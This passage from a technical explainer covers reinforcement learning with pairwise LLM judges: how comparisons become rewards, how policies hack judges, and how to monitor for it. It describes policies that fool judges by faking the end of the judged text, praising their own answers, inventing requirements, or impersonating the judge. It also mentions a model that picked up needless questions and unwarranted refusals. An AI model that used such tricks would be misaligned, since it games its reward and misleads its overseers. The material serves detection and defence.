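Reflection subtracts a linear penalty for the length of the final answer, along with a cost for reasoning effort. With anchors, such a penalty can be the only thing that determines the advantages in a group. Suppose four responses all get the top verdict of 1, have 400, 420, 440 and 460 words, and lose 0.01 per 100 words. Their rewards are 0.960, 0.958, 0.956 and 0.954, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A 20-word difference then has as much effect as a full level of preference otherwise would. The code should therefore drop groups whose verdicts are all tied before it subtracts the penalty.

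Reflection used a different kind of penalty for other faults. After training on tasks that required clarifying questions, Beam began asking unnecessary ones in ordinary conversations. Reflection added two graders, one for padding, such as needless follow-up questions, and one for withheld content, such as unwarranted refusals. It set each penalty according to how often the grader's flags agreed with human labels, and multiplied the preference reward by the resulting factors.

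Multiplying by a penalty factor suits rewards between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.7 lowers a reward of 1 by 0.3 and leaves a reward of 0 unchanged. Multiplication is unsafe with Bradley–Terry strengths because they can be negative. Multiplying −1.1 by 0.7 gives −0.77, so the penalty would raise the reward for a faulty response.

Win rates can also be combined with ordinary scores. When *Pref-GRPO* added a score for how well an image matches its prompt, results on UniGenBench rose from 69.46 to 70.02 and on GenEval from 70.53 to 71.26. Four measures of image quality fell slightly, but the images showed no obvious sign that the policy was exploiting the score.

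### Three attempts at training Beam

Even when the rewards are combined well, the policy can learn to exploit the judge. Reflection's first recipe for training Beam against anchors improved the model early on, but performance then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. With the second recipe, which used stronger judges and anchors, performance leveled off early. For the third, Reflection fixed the reward exploits it had found, and performance rose throughout training.

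Reflection measured this with a separate judge that it had calibrated on human preferences. The judge compared each version of Beam with six models, from weak to strong, on 455 prompts, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned the results into Elo ratings. These ratings predicted that the final version would beat GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred the final version 56.3% of the time.

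This agreement is encouraging, but such a close match is partly luck. Reflection normally collected ratings on 200 to 300 prompts at a time, and even with 300 comparisons, the human figure would have a standard error of nearly 3 points. One correct average also doesn't show that the judge in the training loop ranks similar responses correctly.

The human ratings also showed why a judge needs recalibration. Early in training, raters cared most about whether a response covered every part of the request, but later they cared more about whether it stayed focused. A judge calibrated on the early responses would have kept encouraging longer answers.

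### When a second judge is fooled too

Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges on labels from gpt-oss-120b, a larger model whose verdicts they treated as correct. The judge that answered immediately matched those labels 90.0% of the time, and the one that reasoned first matched them 94.8%. Each judge then supplied round-robin rewards for training an 8-billion-parameter policy.

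When the policy was trained with the non-reasoning judge, its rating from that judge rose while its rating from gpt-oss-120b fell. With the reasoning judge, both ratings rose. The policy trained with the reasoning judge also scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. OpenAI's much stronger o3 model scored 92.4% and 86.8%.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the policy had learned to manipulate judges. It wrote text that looked like the end of the material to be judged, praised its own answer, and invented requirements that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's and preferred the response that met them.

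Policies trained with pointwise reasoning judges learned similar tricks. Adding rules against them to the prompt of gpt-oss-120b didn't work, despite several attempts. A pairwise prompt gives the policy another way to exploit the judge, because text in one response can also lower the judge's assessment of the other.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems, where they could check every answer. A weaker model judged the policy's solutions one at a time. The reward kept rising, while the judge's agreement with the truth and eventually the policy's accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge checked less and less, and its responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

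To fix this, they also trained the same model to criticize solutions, and showed each critique to the judge. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached a peak of 77.3%. Critiques needed a word limit because critics otherwise won almost every time by writing at length.

### Which conversion is harder to exploit?

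Experiments with images favor win rates, which largely prevented the drift toward dark images in *Pref-GRPO*. Raw scores from HPSv2, another reward model, did more damage than UnifiedReward's, oversaturating colors until image quality collapsed around step 160. *Pref-GRPO* attributes these failures to GRPO magnifying tiny score gaps, along with the reward model's small biases. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which generates driving videos, pointwise rewards sometimes led to artifacts from reward exploitation, while pairwise win rates consistently gave better-looking vehicles. That comparison covered five scenarios and changed both the reward model and how its outputs were converted into rewards.

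In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, the policy exploited the judge faster when Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once than when they showed it one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Part of the reason may be that many pairs contain no difference in correctness. If 70% of solutions are correct, then in at least 58% of random pairs for the same problem, both are right or both are wrong. A pairwise judge still has to pick a winner in those pairs, so it chooses based on style.

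The conversion also affects how strongly training reinforces a new trick. Suppose one response in a group of eight uses a trick that always fools the judge. This table shows how far its advantage exceeds the average of the other seven:

| Conversion | Lead in advantage |
|---|---|
| Pointwise, the other seven scores equal | 3.02 |
| Single knockout | 2.31 |
| Round robin without cycles | 1.75 |
| One anchor, four of eight win | 1.14 |

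Round robins and anchors therefore slow the spread of a rare trick compared with a pointwise reward that gives it an extreme score. The trick still spreads because its advantage is positive. None of these experiments tests anchors, round robins and knockouts with the same judge to see which the policy exploits first.

### Finding weaknesses before training

A policy can't learn a trick that it never produces, so *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) recommends measuring, before training, how often the judge accepts each kind of bad answer and how often the policy writes it. In the paper's experiments with judges that check answers against a reference, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the base policy fell into any of 14 known categories of bad answer. The policy exploited the more accurate of two judges in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. A judge's accuracy on a benchmark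 therefore doesn't show how safe the judge is to use with a particular policy.

Reflection uses a formula to predict how quickly a behavior will spread. If $p$ is the share of responses that show it and $L$ is the log-odds of $p$, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,p(1-p)$$

Here $g$ is the behavior's lead in reward over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within the group, and $k$ is a constant estimated from one earlier run. A few dozen groups are enough to estimate $p$ and $g$. Reflection correctly predicted whether unwanted behaviors would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and used such predictions to design filters and changes to the reward.

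The formula also explains why problems can appear suddenly. If $g$ stays the same, a problem takes about ten times as long to grow from 0.1% to 1% of responses as from 1% to 10%. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with pointwise reasoning judges, where ratings rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. A short trial run that looks healthy is therefore weak evidence that a long run will stay healthy.

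### A monitoring routine

Before training, set aside about 300 prompts and several anchors of different strengths for each, none of which the training uses. Every 100 steps, have the current policy answer these prompts and record the following:

| Measure | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against frozen anchors | It falls, or jumps suddenly | The policy has got worse or found a trick |
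| Second judge's win rate | It falls while the training judge's rises | The policy exploits the training judge |
| Response length | It rises along with the win rate | The judge prefers long answers |
| Length of the judge's reasoning | It shrinks steadily | The judge has stopped checking |
| Flip rate | It rises | Responses are too similar, or position bias is growing |
| Cycle rate | It approaches 25% of triples | Verdicts are close to guesses |
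| Share of groups without signal | It rises | Anchors are too easy or too hard, or responses have become alike |

Flips and cycles are worth measuring on groups from the current policy, using the tests described earlier. A sudden drop in both also deserves attention, because the judge's verdicts become very consistent when the policy finds a trick that always works on it.

How to measure the share of groups without signal depends on how the judge's comparisons are converted into rewards. With anchors, it is the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward before any format reward or length penalty is added. A round robin of eight responses never produces such a group unless the judge can declare ties, so the cycle rate has to be used instead.

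The second judge should come from a different model family, and its verdicts must not affect the reward, or the policy will learn to exploit it too. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests having a second judge flag suspicious responses, then comparing the share flagged among all responses with the share flagged among those that the training reward scores above the starting model's. If 5% of all responses are flagged but 20% of those with improved rewards are, the training reward is favoring the flagged behavior.

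Because one trick can fool several judges, someone also has to read the responses. If 5% of them contain a trick, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 39%, so it helps to read the highest-rewarded responses as well.

Comparing 300 responses with one anchor each, in both orders and with two judges, takes 1,200 judge calls. Comparing every pair in 50 groups of eight responses, in both orders, takes another 2,800. A training run with 128 prompts per step and a round robin among eight responses per prompt makes about 358,000 calls in 100 steps, so these checks add about 1%.

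With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a change of 2 or 3 points between checkpoints is not a reason to stop training. If the two judges clearly diverge, or a reader finds a trick, the safest response is to return to a checkpoint from before the problem appeared and change the reward. Continuing with the same reward will usually make the trick more common.
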